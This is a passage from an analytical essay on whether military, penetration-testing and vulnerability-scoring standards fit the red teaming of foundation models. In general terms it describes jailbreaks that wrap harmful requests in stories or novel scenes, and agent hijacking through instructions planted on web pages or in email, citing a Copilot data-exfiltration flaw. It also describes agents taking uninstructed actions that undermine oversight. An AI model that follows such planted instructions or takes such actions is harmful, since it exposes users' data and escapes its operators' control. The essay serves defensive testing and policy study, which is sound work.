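# Existing red teaming standards and whether they apply to foundation models

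## What red teaming, standards and foundation models are

Red teaming is the practice of testing a plan, an organisation or a system by acting as its adversary. The testers, called the red team, look for weaknesses by trying to exploit them, then tell the owner what they found. Armed forces, computer security firms and bank supervisors use the method, and many of them follow written handbooks or standards. AI developers now use it on foundation models, also called general-purpose models, which learn from broad data and which people can adapt to many uses. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models.

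### Red teams, penetration tests, benchmarks and audits

People commission these four kinds of check for different reasons, and a good result on one does not stand in for another.

The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an enterprise. The team aims to improve security by demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. Its target is the whole organisation. NIST describes a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. A red team trying to get money out of a bank may therefore telephone a clerk as well as attack a server.

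A penetration test is a narrower exercise, an authorised attempt to break into a defined computer system and report how it was done. NIST's *penetration testing* entry lists seven definitions from different official documents, several of which specify that the testers work under constraints. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* overview describes the usual sequence. The testers agree the scope and obtain authorisation, scan the system, exploit what they find, document what an attacker could do from there, and write a report with recommended repairs. The owner gets a list of weaknesses in one system, but may learn little about whether the staff would have noticed an intruder.

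A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used mainly to compare models. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), AI bodies from ten governments give advice on running such tests. They insist on scoring every model by the same criteria, and warn that a benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score near the top or a model has trained on the answers. An ordinary benchmark involves no attacker, and the guidance does not cover red teaming.

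In practice the two methods are used together. A red team finds a kind of failure that nobody had thought of, and a benchmark then measures how often it occurs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on how researchers compare attack results, reports that Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated measurement. It also notes that automated attack methods have blurred the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking. NIST keeps them separate in its own testing programme. According to its *ARIA Program Companion Document*, model testing is for confirming claimed capabilities, red teaming is for provoking failures, and field testing is for examining what happens in regular use.

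An audit assesses whether an organisation's practices meet written criteria. In NIST's guide to security testing, Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) list finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance as separate purposes. An auditor may ask for a penetration test as evidence, but treating a red-team exercise as an audit is riskier. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier warning that red teaming "is not an audit" and that people who mistake it for one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. That seems plausible, because staff who expect to be graded have a reason to withhold information.

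### How a foundation model becomes a product

A language model starts as a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model, which will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Because developers don't program the model's abilities one by one, testers have no complete specification to check it against, unlike with most software.

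The next stage, post-training, makes the base model useful. The developer trains it on sample conversations, ratings of its answers and problems with checkable solutions, and also trains it to refuse certain requests. Improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* article.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from producing harmful output or taking harmful action. Refusal training is one safeguard, and others work outside the model's weights. A filter may screen the user's message before it reaches the model, another may screen the reply, and staff may watch accounts for signs of misuse. Any safeguard can fail, so developers combine several across training, deployment and later monitoring. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth. A jailbreak is a user input that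 gets a model to break its own rules.

The public uses a product built around the model. A company adds standing instructions that the user does not see, filters, and perhaps a search function. The same model can power a homework tutor and an insurer's help desk, and a reply that is harmless in one may be a serious fault in the other.

An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text. The surrounding software, called scaffolding, carries out requests the model writes, such as opening a web page, and adds the results to the model's input. The model then chooses its next step, and the loop repeats. This makes agent hijacking (also called indirect prompt injection) possible, in which an outsider plants instructions in data the agent reads to make it act against its user. The attack can work because the model receives both the user's instructions and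 the outsider's as text, and may follow the wrong ones.

For foundation models, "red teaming" has acquired a looser meaning. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?*, a brief from an association of leading AI developers, defines it as a structured process for probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. A 2023 US executive order gave the term a similar legal definition. That same year, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that much of this activity consists of typing clever prompts, which some experts consider closer to stress testing than to imitating a real attack. CSET also distinguished two concerns that the term covers: AI safety, which means reducing harm from misuse or malfunction, and AI security, which means defending the system against malicious actors, including those who would steal the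 model or tamper with its training data.

### Standards, specifications, guidance and law

The formal meaning of "standard" is stricter than the everyday one, which covers almost any document with rules in it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish many international standards, define a standard in their drafting rules as a document, based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use (ISO/IEC, 2021). Consensus means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a matter of substance, and it does not require unanimity. Under the current procedures, a draft International Standard passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating national members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes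 cast are against (ISO/IEC, 2026).

A technical specification has less consensus behind it than a full standard. ISO and IEC can publish one when the subject is still developing or when a draft has not won enough support to become a full standard. It still needs approval from two-thirds of participating members, but the limit on negative votes does not apply. Two competing specifications on the same subject may coexist. A technical report contains only information, so there is nothing in it to conform to.

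Conforming to a standard or a technical specification works the same way. Drafters write requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". An organisation that claims conformance has to meet every applicable requirement but may depart from recommendations. ISO/IEC also insist that every requirement be objectively verifiable, and they ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". They do not allow a standard to specify a product's reliability if no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. Under these rules, a committee would have to state something that an outsider could check and could not simply require "adequate" red teaming.

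A testing standard prescribes how to test a model, so a developer's conformity to it doesn't show that the model did well unless the same document or another one sets a pass mark.

Voluntary guidance carries no such formal claim. An example is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST's AI testing centre wrote with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA. (Earlier documents call the centre CAISI, but this one calls it CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the document's term for advanced AI.) It offers ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. A developer may adopt only some of them, so when it announces that it "follows" the guidance, a reader has to ask which ones.

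None of these documents is binding by itself. ISO/IEC say this about their own, and add that a law or contract can create an obligation by referring to the document. For example, companies that handle card payments agree by contract to follow the payment card industry's security standard, which requires penetration tests on a regular schedule and after system changes, according to LIMSWiki's *Penetration test* article. When a law creates the obligation, the organisation can't choose whether to take part, and a regulator or court decides whether it has complied. The EU's AI Act is one such law, and *AVISE* (2026), a paper on AI security testing, cites it as making adversarial testing a necessity.

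### Five questions, and a model to try them on

Feffer and colleagues drew up a bank of questions for anyone planning to red-team an AI system, covering the time before, during and after the exercise. Much of it comes down to five matters that the writers of any testing standard have to settle:

1. What is under test, and where does it end?
2. Who is the adversary?
3. When is the testing enough?
4. What counts as a finding, and how serious is it?
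5. What happens afterwards?

A developer releasing a general-purpose model might let subscribers chat with it, connect it to their email and a web browser, and have it run code and send messages for them. Other companies might pay to build the model into their products, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A bank's payment system, by contrast, receives an instruction, checks who sent it and whether the funds are available, and moves the money.

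The bank can mark the boundary of its system on a diagram, though outside suppliers may complicate this. The developer could test the base model, the model after refusal training, the chat product with its filters, the agent with its tools, or a product that a customer later builds. The choice affects the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, when Microsoft tested GPT-4, more than 20 experts first probed the raw model without Microsoft's safeguards. More than 50 then tested Bing Chat, the product built on it, with safeguards in place and still found new risks. Even a fixed version can start to behave differently. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider's configuration changes can alter a model's behaviour in ways that overall scores do not reveal.

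To define the adversary, testers need a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what they know and can do. The bank's most obvious attacker is a thief, perhaps with help from an employee. For the example model, the user may be the attacker, as when a subscriber wants help with a crime, or the victim, as when a stranger hijacks the agent through a web page. There may also be no attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise either human oversight of the agent or the operator's limits on its task. They exclude actions that result from prompt injection, because someone gave the instruction. Insiders are also possible attackers, but *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that most AI experts fail to consider them.

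Deciding when to stop testing is hard for both organisations, but the bank can at least list its servers and interfaces and agree how long the work will last. The example model accepts any text in any language, so its inputs can't be listed in the same way. Developers and researchers often talk about coverage, which the public red teaming paper *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) explains as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". Hours of effort are a poor measure of coverage. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there.

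Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing, partly because of the number of prompts required. If a model fails on a proportion *p* of prompts, and testers try *n* independent prompts, the chance that they see no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of one in 100 and 300 prompts, that chance is about 5%, so seeing no failures is good evidence that the true rate is lower. With a failure rate of one in a million, the chance is 99.97%, so the same result is almost no evidence that the true rate is lower. Testers would need about three million prompts to be as confident as before. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates which failure rates can be ruled out with a given budget. It also extends the reasoning to adaptive attacks, for which the independence assumption no longer holds. The strength of the evidence then depends on how well a procedure distinguishes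 a safe model from an unsafe one, which a high rate of successful attacks does not establish.

A finding at the bank is usually easy to recognise, since an unauthorised payment either went through or did not, and the amount gives a first idea of how serious it is. The developer needs a person or another model to judge whether a reply was harmful. The same prompt may produce a refusal one time and harmful instructions the next, so a standard also has to specify how many repetitions are needed to establish a finding. Seriousness depends on more than the wording of a reply. In its account of biosecurity testing in the Frontier Model Forum brief, Anthropic says that one alarming output alone is not enough to cause real-world harm, which takes reliable information across many subtasks. For agents, NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set their own severity scores for incidents and near-misses,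 and leave further work on such scores for the future.

Afterwards, the bank repairs the flaw, has the testers repeat the attack, and reports to its management and perhaps its supervisor. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but retraining may change behaviour that the testers had already checked, so repeating only the successful attack is not enough. The developer also has to decide whom to tell. Publishing a jailbreak helps other developers defend their models, but it also helps attackers. Only half of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led to the public release of specific harmful examples. A standard could leave that choice to the developer or specify who must receive the findings and by when.

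## Military red teams and their handbooks, 2003–2021

Armed forces simulated their enemies long before anyone wrote guidance on it. In the early nineteenth century, Prussian officers used Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for their own army and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red represented the Soviet Union. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta trace the idea of a "red team" to these games in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*.

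In 2003 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, used a much wider definition. Its report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, counts three kinds of group as red teams: stand-ins for an adversary, devil's advocates who criticise a plan or propose another, and advisory boards that give a senior official independent judgement. An organisation sets up each kind to challenge its own plans and assumptions. The Board's chairman called the Defense Department's record with red teams "mixed at best".

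### Independence and access to decision-makers

Most of the causes of failure the task force listed concern the red team's place in the organisation. A red team may start guessing what its sponsor wants to hear, or be so far removed from decisions that nobody has to respond to it. It may also know too little about the programme it criticises, or leak its findings and lose the trust of the people in charge. The task force wanted red teams to have "independence with accountability" and what it called top cover, meaning support from senior leaders so that unwelcome findings at least get a serious hearing.

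The task force's main example of success was the US Navy's security programme for its ballistic missile submarines. The Navy started the programme in the early 1970s to find weaknesses that the Soviet Union might exploit, and it was still running in 2003. The team had stable funding, access to the details of the submarine programme and freedom to criticise. It answered to a senior official outside that programme's management who had the power to order changes.

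A missile defence project shows what can happen without that last condition. Its organisers asked small groups of young officers and civilians, most of them recent engineering graduates, to design ways of defeating US missile defences, and gave them no classified information. The groups built several devices that worked well enough to demonstrate in flight tests, but the task force could not tell whether the project had much effect on the missile defence programme.

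The task force was blunter about Millennium Challenge 2002, a large exercise that its organisers had billed as an experiment with some free play for the opposing side. After hearing the concerns of the opposing side's commander, the task force judged the exercise "more demonstration than experiment" because the organisers had orchestrated events so as to prevent free play.

The US Army opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), a school for red teamers, in 2005. UFMCS (2019) described the job as challenging planning assumptions, analysing independently, examining courses of action and identifying vulnerabilities. The *Red Team Handbook* sets out the school's methods, and the staff describe it as neither a checklist nor doctrine. A unit therefore can't conform to it in the ISO/IEC sense of the word.

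The UK Ministry of Defence published *A guide to red teaming* in 2010, revised it in 2013, and released the third edition as the *Red Teaming Handbook* in 2021. The handbook's vocabulary can confuse outsiders, because a "red team" is any group that rigorously challenges plans and assumptions, while a group that plays the enemy is a "red cell". The Ministry advises keeping a red cell apart from its own side's planners, if possible in another location, so that it doesn't know their intentions. A team reviewing the logic of a plan, however, has to see the plan and the evidence behind it.

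A British red team needs a sponsor, who sets the question, the scope and, where necessary, the team's authority. The sponsor must be prepared to act on the findings. The Ministry recommends four to eight members, deliberately including both experts and non-experts in the subject. The team reports to the sponsor in writing, in a briefing or both. These arrangements are looser than the rules of engagement that penetration testers agree with a client, and the Ministry does not ask the sponsor to respond to the findings in writing.

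By 2021 the Ministry had also moved away from formal red teams, which it considered slow to set up and resource-intensive. Most of the third edition covers techniques that people can apply to their own work. Staffing is a problem in the US too. *Maximize Your Returns*, an Army War College article, argues that the Army lacks trained red teamers at every level of command, particularly from the division down. The British solution is practical, but people who review their own plans give up the independence that the Defense Science Board most wanted to protect.

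### Four techniques applied to one decision

The Ministry's handbook has a worked example set in an invented country, Fantasia, where someone is setting off car bombs in the capital. Fantasia is at war with its neighbour Beravia and also faces two internal groups. The Jugland Liberation Front is a separatist group in the south, and the Fantasian Brotherhood is a movement inside the army that wants to oust the government and end the war. The general staff might blame the Front for the bombs and propose to move a brigade from the capital to attack the Front's southern bases.

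For a key assumptions check, UFMCS has the group write out its reasoning and list every premise, stated or unstated, that the conclusion needs. The group then asks why each must be true, when it might fail and what happens to the conclusion if it does. The Ministry suggests looking for phrases such as "typically" and "experience has shown", which often hide an assumption. The assumptions behind the Fantasian plan include that the Front planted the bombs, that its bombers depend on the southern bases, that the capital can spare a brigade and that Beravia won't take advantage of the move.

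UFMCS also teaches a way to estimate how likely it is that all of a plan's assumptions hold. Participants anonymously write down how confident they are in each assumption, and the group averages the answers for each one and multiplies the averages. In the handbook's example, the averages for six assumptions run from 75% to 93%, and their product is about 36%, which is the chance that all six hold if they are independent. (The handbook at one point labels this the chance that at least one is false, which would be 64%.) A plan can therefore be more likely than not to contain a false assumption even when each assumption looks fairly safe.

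The team uses analysis of competing hypotheses to test the belief that the Front is responsible for the bombings. It lists mutually exclusive explanations, in this case that the Front, the Brotherhood or Beravian special forces carried them out, and compares each with the evidence in a table. The Ministry's evidence includes who has used this method of attack before, who has claimed responsibility and whose aims the bombings serve. The team marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, then ranks the explanations by how little evidence contradicts them. Supporting evidence counts for less because it may fit several explanations equally well. Finally, the team checks whether the ranking would change if an important item turned out to be wrong.

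The Ministry's example ranks the Front as most likely to be behind the bombs, followed by the Brotherhood and then the Beravians. This is consistent with the general staff's belief, but the possibility that the Brotherhood is responsible matters a good deal to this plan, because in that case attacking the Front's bases won't stop the bombs, and some of the bombers' friends may be serving in the brigade.

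UFMCS converts the table into scores. An inconsistent item counts as −1 and any other item as 0. The team then multiplies each −1 by two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the source's credibility and one for the item's relevance. In an example with five suspects in a checkpoint bombing, the totals are −6, −6, −4, −2 and 0, so the fifth is the leading suspect. A weakness of this method is that a suspect whom nobody has investigated would also score 0.

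In a premortem, which UFMCS adapted from the psychologist Gary Klein, the group assumes that the plan has already failed and explains why. Participants write down causes alone before anyone speaks, then read them out in turn without comment from the others, so that the list includes junior officers' concerns. The Ministry adds a second stage, in which the group works backwards from each cause to a decision that the planners control. For example, the group might say that the bombings continued because the bomb-makers were still in the capital, and that the staff didn't know this because the brigade left before the police had finished investigating. The planners can change the departure date.

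In devil's advocacy, one person argues that the plan will fail and gives reasons. The name comes from an office that Pope Sixtus V created in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. The Ministry prefers someone who had little part in writing the plan, and advises rotating the role. It also warns that a token exercise can be worse than none, because the planners come away more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested. An AI developer that publicises a brief red-team exercise runs the same risk.

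### Experiments on competing hypotheses

Intelligence organisations recommend some of these techniques to their analysts, but Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) noted in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* that nobody had tested such methods rigorously. They tested one of them, analysis of competing hypotheses, by comparing analysts who had recently trained in the technique and used it on a probability task with analysts from the same cohort who had neither trained in it nor used it. The trained group's probabilities were slightly less accurate and also less coherent, which means that they broke rules such as the one that the probabilities of all the possible explanations must add up to 100%.

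*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the participants in that experiment handled the information. They were fifty intelligence analysts, randomly assigned to use the technique or not. Those who used it were less likely to take account of relevant base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before any evidence about the particular case. The layout of the table may partly explain this, since it directs attention to whether each item fits each explanation and has no obvious place for a base rate. Both papers use the same fifty people, so they count as one experiment.

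The results of *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) are harder to interpret. The paper predicted that participants would favour evidence of guilt, but both groups favoured evidence of innocence. There was therefore no bias of the expected kind for the technique to reduce, and participants also seem not to have applied it properly.

This evidence doesn't settle whether a skilled team would benefit from the technique. UFMCS considers it most effective when members of a small group use it to challenge one another's assessments, and a probability task doesn't reproduce the work of a planning staff that has to persuade a commander. But the experiment with analysts doesn't support the claim that the technique improves judgement, so a standard that required it for AI would have little evidence to justify the requirement.

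### A key assumptions check on releasing a model

The check is easy to apply to the earlier example of a developer releasing a general-purpose model that can send email for its users. Suppose the staff recommend release on the grounds that the model refused nearly all harmful requests in testing, filters will catch most of the rest, business customers will add their own safeguards, and the developer can fix whatever remains. The table uses invented but plausible evidence to rate the assumptions on the Ministry's scale of supported, caveated and unsupported.

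| Assumption | Evidence | Rating | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers will ask for the same kinds of thing as the testers did | Two weeks of testing, all in English | Unsupported | The refusal rate may not hold in other languages |
| Filters catch what refusal training misses | A separate test of each, none of the two together | Unsupported | Far more harmful replies get through than expected |
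| Customers will add safeguards | Contracts require them, but nobody checks | Caveated | Some products run with the developer's safeguards alone |
| The released model is the one that the testers used | The developer has frozen the version | Supported | The test results may no longer apply |
| The developer can fix problems after release | It controls the weights, but can't recall a message the agent has sent | Caveated | Some harm is permanent |

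The second row shows why the exercise is worth doing. If refusal training fails on one harmful request in 100 and the filters miss one in 100, the staff may expect one in 10,000 to get past both. That estimate assumes the two fail independently. If the same disguised wording defeats both, as many as one in 100 could get through.

UFMCS recommends drawing lines between assumptions that depend on one another, then questioning the one with the most lines first. In this table, that is the assumption that the version is frozen, because the first two rows rely on tests of that version and the last involves changing it. The assumption's "supported" rating no longer holds after the first update.

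A team could do all this in an afternoon and produce useful recommendations, such as testing the safeguards together and holding back the email feature. Whether anyone acts on them depends on the sponsor, and a developer with a launch date has a reason to choose a sponsor who won't delay the launch.

### Has AI red teaming lost its purpose?

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta think AI developers have largely abandoned this kind of work. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, they describe red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise that should begin before anyone builds anything, and complain that AI companies mostly look for flaws in finished models. They write that a red team should first ask whether the problem needs AI at all, whom the system will affect, how someone might misuse it and what it must never be allowed to do. They would have the red team continue through design, data, development,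 deployment, maintenance and retirement, and treat tests of the model itself as a separate, complementary activity.

Their history is slightly oversimplified. Red pieces in Kriegsspiel represented an enemy to fight, so attacking is at least as old a part of the tradition as questioning assumptions. Some AI red teams also test more than the model, as Microsoft did when it tested Bing Chat with its safeguards in place. The three propose their framework without reporting a trial of it, and they concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically.

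Majumdar and his colleagues seem right about timing, though. A red team that arrives when the model is finished is badly placed to ask whether an agent should be able to send email unsupervised. The Defense Science Board heard the same complaint in 2003 from US Joint Forces Command, whose representatives wanted red teams involved before anyone had committed large amounts of money "(and therefore egos / careers)" to a concept. The task force also warned that a heavy-handed red team brought in too early can kill a promising idea, a risk that Majumdar and his colleagues don't dwell on.

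Earlier and broader questioning would still leave most of the testing to do. The assumptions check raised the possibility that one disguised request could get past both refusal training and the filters, but finding one means writing and running perhaps many thousands of candidates. Planners can often foresee how a brigade's move will go wrong because they understand roads, weather and troops, but nobody can predict a model's reply from the wording of a prompt in the same way. Discussion can't measure a failure rate either, because the percentages in UFMCS's arithmetic are only the participants' opinions.

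The handbooks' methods for imitating an enemy also apply more narrowly. The UK Ministry of Defence has a red cell work out an adversary's likely behaviour from its circumstances, beliefs, motives and values. This helps testers imitate a fraudster who plants instructions on a web page, but it is much less useful for predicting when an AI agent will take a harmful action that nobody asked for.

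## Penetration-testing manuals and vulnerability disclosure, from 2001

Unlike military planners, penetration testers can attack the real system and see what happens. Manual writers want the work to be consistent, so that a tester doesn't fixate on one promising attack and a colleague can repeat the test later. But a fixed method can also narrow the search. *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (Albrecht and Jensen, 2020) gives the example of a manual with nothing on IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Testers who follow it will miss attacks that use IPv6 unless they go beyond the manual.

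Albrecht and Jensen cite a 2015 survey that asked 32 testing firms what had influenced their methods. Ten named the *Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* (OSSTMM), six named the *Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) and three named NIST's guide, SP 800-115. Half mentioned OWASP, a web security organisation, though few of them named its testing guide.

### OSSTMM and the size of an attack surface

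OSSTMM comes from ISECOM, a non-profit institute that Pete Herzog founded in 2001. Herzog's *The New ISO Hacking Standard* (2010) dates the manual's first release to January 2001, though Albrecht and Jensen put it in 2000. The third version, ISECOM's *OSSTMM 3* (2010), covers buildings and staff as well as computer networks. ISECOM is still working on a fourth.

The manual's most distinctive feature is the "rav", a single number for how well an organisation has covered its attack surface, the points where outsiders can interact with it and no control is in place. The tester first counts the openings, which include visible targets, points of access, and places where one part of the system accepts requests from another without checking their source. A building with two doors and five windows that open has an access count of seven, and sealing them all reduces it to zero.

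The tester then gives credit for controls. ISECOM recognises ten kinds, such as authentication, and counts each as a tenth of an opening because it considers an opening with all ten effectively closed. If each of the seven doors and windows had three controls, the credit would be 2.1, leaving 4.9 openings uncovered. Next the tester subtracts for "limitations", or flaws in the protection, weighting each by the openings and controls around it. A spreadsheet converts the result to a logarithmic scale on which 100 means that controls and openings balance. ISECOM treats these scores as comparable across any targets, so a 95 is supposed to mean the same for 1,000 computers, ten computers or a building.

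Albrecht and Jensen consider ISECOM's score meaningless. They argue that whether a system is secure depends on what an attacker wants to do to it, so a computer with a flaw that requires physical access and a server that attackers can flood with traffic have no natural ranking. ISECOM deliberately left threats and risk out of the score because it regards risk estimates as biased. Albrecht and Jensen reply that the score therefore measures what is easy to count instead of what the tester needs to know. They based their critique on a close reading of the manual and didn't test whether organisations with high scores suffer fewer break-ins. Their argument still seems right to the extent that a defence can only be good or bad against a particular threat.

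The problem is worse for a foundation model. ISECOM counts a person who answers queries as one point of access, no matter how many different questions people might ask. By the same rule, the example model's chat window would count once, whether the model discussed only opening hours or also explained how to make a bomb. The developer could also count its terms of use as a control, since ISECOM counts a sign threatening to prosecute trespassers as one.

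The manual's rules on honest reporting are more useful. ISECOM wants testers to list the targets they did not test and the results they could not determine, partly so that nobody can get a good score by testing only the well-defended parts. It also tells analysts to look for signs that testers cut corners, such as fewer tests on each successive target. An AI red team could adopt both rules unchanged and report, for example, which languages and tools it never tried.

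### PTES and SP 800-115

*The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES) divides a penetration test into seven stages: pre-engagement, intelligence gathering, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation (what an intruder could do next) and reporting. PTES is not a standard in the ISO/IEC sense. It is labelled version 1.0, and a promised second version was to add levels of intensity, so that a client could specify how sophisticated an adversary it expects. Such levels would also help in testing AI, because a bored teenager and a well-funded criminal group will put very different amounts of effort into a jailbreak.

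NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) covers similar ground in four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Reporting runs alongside the other three, and testers can return to discovery based on what they learn during an attack. The guide is still in use. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a US government contract template from May 2025, lists it among its reference documents.

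These manuals describe how to run a test. Many testers use ATT&CK, a public catalogue, to find out what real attackers do. MITRE (2026), the US non-profit research organisation that publishes it, describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques based on real-world observations. A tactic is an attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as sending a deceptive email. A red team that wants to imitate a particular criminal group can look up the techniques that group has used.

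According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on ordinary organisations, and profiles 178 groups that carry them out. It adds techniques in which attackers target AI or use it, and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The catalogue would help the developer of the example model to test the servers that hold the weights. It has much less to offer on a subscriber who simply asks for help with a crime, because that person doesn't have to break into anything. (MITRE has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.)

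### SP 800-115 applied to the example model

**Planning** transfers well. Scarfone and colleagues provide a template for the rules of engagement, the written agreement on what testers may do. It lists the names of everyone involved, the schedule, the testers' equipment, the systems they may attack and an "exclude list" of systems they may not. It also covers data handling, reports, and when to halt a test and how to resume it. The leader of the test team and the client's senior management sign the agreement.

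For the example model, the developer would specify the exact model version, the filters and standing instructions around it, and the tools the agent may use. The exclude list might contain every real subscriber's mailbox, and the testers might agree to halt if the agent sends a message to anyone outside the test. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* warns that a client can't give permission on behalf of its suppliers, so testers also need consent from any company that hosts part of the target. This matters for an agent because it spends much of its time on other people's websites and mail servers.

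The rules on data need extending. Scarfone and colleagues treat test results as sensitive because they would help someone break into the client's systems. A working recipe for a poison is dangerous even in the hands of someone who has no interest in the developer. The material can also harm the testers, and Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend limiting their exposure to it and providing recovery services. (Most of the paper's authors work at Carnegie Mellon University.)

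Pricing is a smaller difficulty. In PTES's example, a client pays $100,000 for a test of 100 internet addresses, then expects to pay $1,000 for a test of one important application because it has only one address, even though the application may need far more work than that. A foundation model is an extreme case, since almost everything worth testing is behind one text box.

**Discovery** on an ordinary network means finding the client's computers, the ports (numbered entry points for traffic) on which they respond and the software behind each port, then comparing that software with a database of known flaws. This works for the developer's servers, the environment where the agent runs code and the connections to email. For the model itself, discovery would have to mean listing the kinds of harm it might do, the languages and file types it accepts, and every source from which a stranger's text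 could reach the agent. A scan can't produce that list, so nobody can be sure it is complete.

Comparison with known flaws is also weaker for foundation models. Two copies of the same version of a program normally have the same flaws, so a tester can learn a lot from the version number. A jailbreak that worked on last month's model may work on this month's, but the tester has to try it to find out. Scarfone and colleagues also allow testers to scan a small sample of machines when all the machines are configured similarly. Testers can't sample prompts with the same confidence, because a small change of wording may turn a refusal into an answer.

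The attack phase applies best to the agent, where it closely resembles an ordinary break-in. Scarfone and colleagues describe a loop in which testers exploit one flaw, use the access it gives them to look around, and then try to gain more access. For example, a tester could plant instructions on a web page, get the agent to read them, find that it will now search the user's mailbox, and then check whether it will forward what it finds.

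It is less clear in the chat product whether an attack has succeeded or failed. SP 800-115 treats a successful exploit as verification of a flaw, and advises testers to try another attack if one proves impossible. With a model, one attempt is not enough to establish either result, because the model can reply differently to the same prompt.

Spring and Bawa, of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argue in *AI Red Teaming* that unpredictable failure is not unique to AI. Ordinary software can have race conditions, which are errors that appear only when operations happen to run in the wrong order. One such error in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s. Spring and Bawa conclude that AI testers should adapt existing software testing methods rather than invent a parallel system.

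Spring and Bawa are right that repeated trials are nothing new, but their comparison works less well once the testers have found the flaw. Engineers may struggle to find the lines of code that cause a race condition, as Spring and Bawa acknowledge, but those lines exist and engineers can rewrite them, whereas a jailbreak usually isn't caused by particular lines of code.

**Reporting** has the same problem. Scarfone and colleagues want the report to trace vulnerabilities to root causes, such as late software updates or poor training, because fixing a cause prevents more than one flaw. For an AI model, the cause is often unknown. The developer may find that requests written as stories get past the model's refusal training but not know why. The report can still identify causes in the organisation, such as a rule that lets the agent send email without the user's approval.

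SP 800-115's method for retesting a fix fails for foundation models. SP 800-115 states that testers can verify a repair only by performing a "mirror copy" of the original test. Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in five, and retraining reduces this to one in 50. If the testers repeat the attack once, they have an 80% chance of a refusal even if the developer has changed nothing. If they repeat it 20 times and the model refuses every time, they have good evidence of improvement, because an unchanged model would do that only about 1% of the time. But an attacker who tries 100 times against the improved model still has an 87% chance of at least one success, assuming independent attempts.

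Another weakness of a mirror copy is that the developer may have trained the model to refuse that particular wording, so testers need new variants of the attack as well as the original. They also need to retest later, since further training can undo a repair. PTES advises firms to set a time limit on retesting in the contract, mainly to avoid working unpaid, and Scarfone and colleagues thought one penetration test a year might be enough for an organisation's network. A developer that updates its model every few weeks can't rely on either arrangement.

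### Identifying and scoring a flaw

Security teams refer to flaws by shared names. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives an identifier to each publicly known flaw in a particular product. Spring and Bawa mention CVE-2021-23017, a flaw in the web server NGINX that could allow an attacker to take over a machine by changing a byte or so of input. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake that lead to these flaws, such as failing to check input. One CWE type may cover many CVE entries.

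Flaws that a developer can fix independently normally get separate CVE identifiers. This rule is hard to apply to jailbreaks. If one prompt hides a harmful request in a story and another hides it in a poem, the developer may have to retrain the model to find out whether one fix stops both.

Agent hijacking fits the system better. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an outsider extract a user's data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The data crossed a clear boundary in the product, and Microsoft could change the software around the model.

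The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. Version 3.1 has eight basic fields and a simple formula, which makes it convenient for an experiment. Suppose a subscriber asks the example model how to make a dangerous chemical, presenting the request as a scene in a novel, and the model explains how on one attempt in five.

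| Field | What the scorer decides | Value for the jailbreak |
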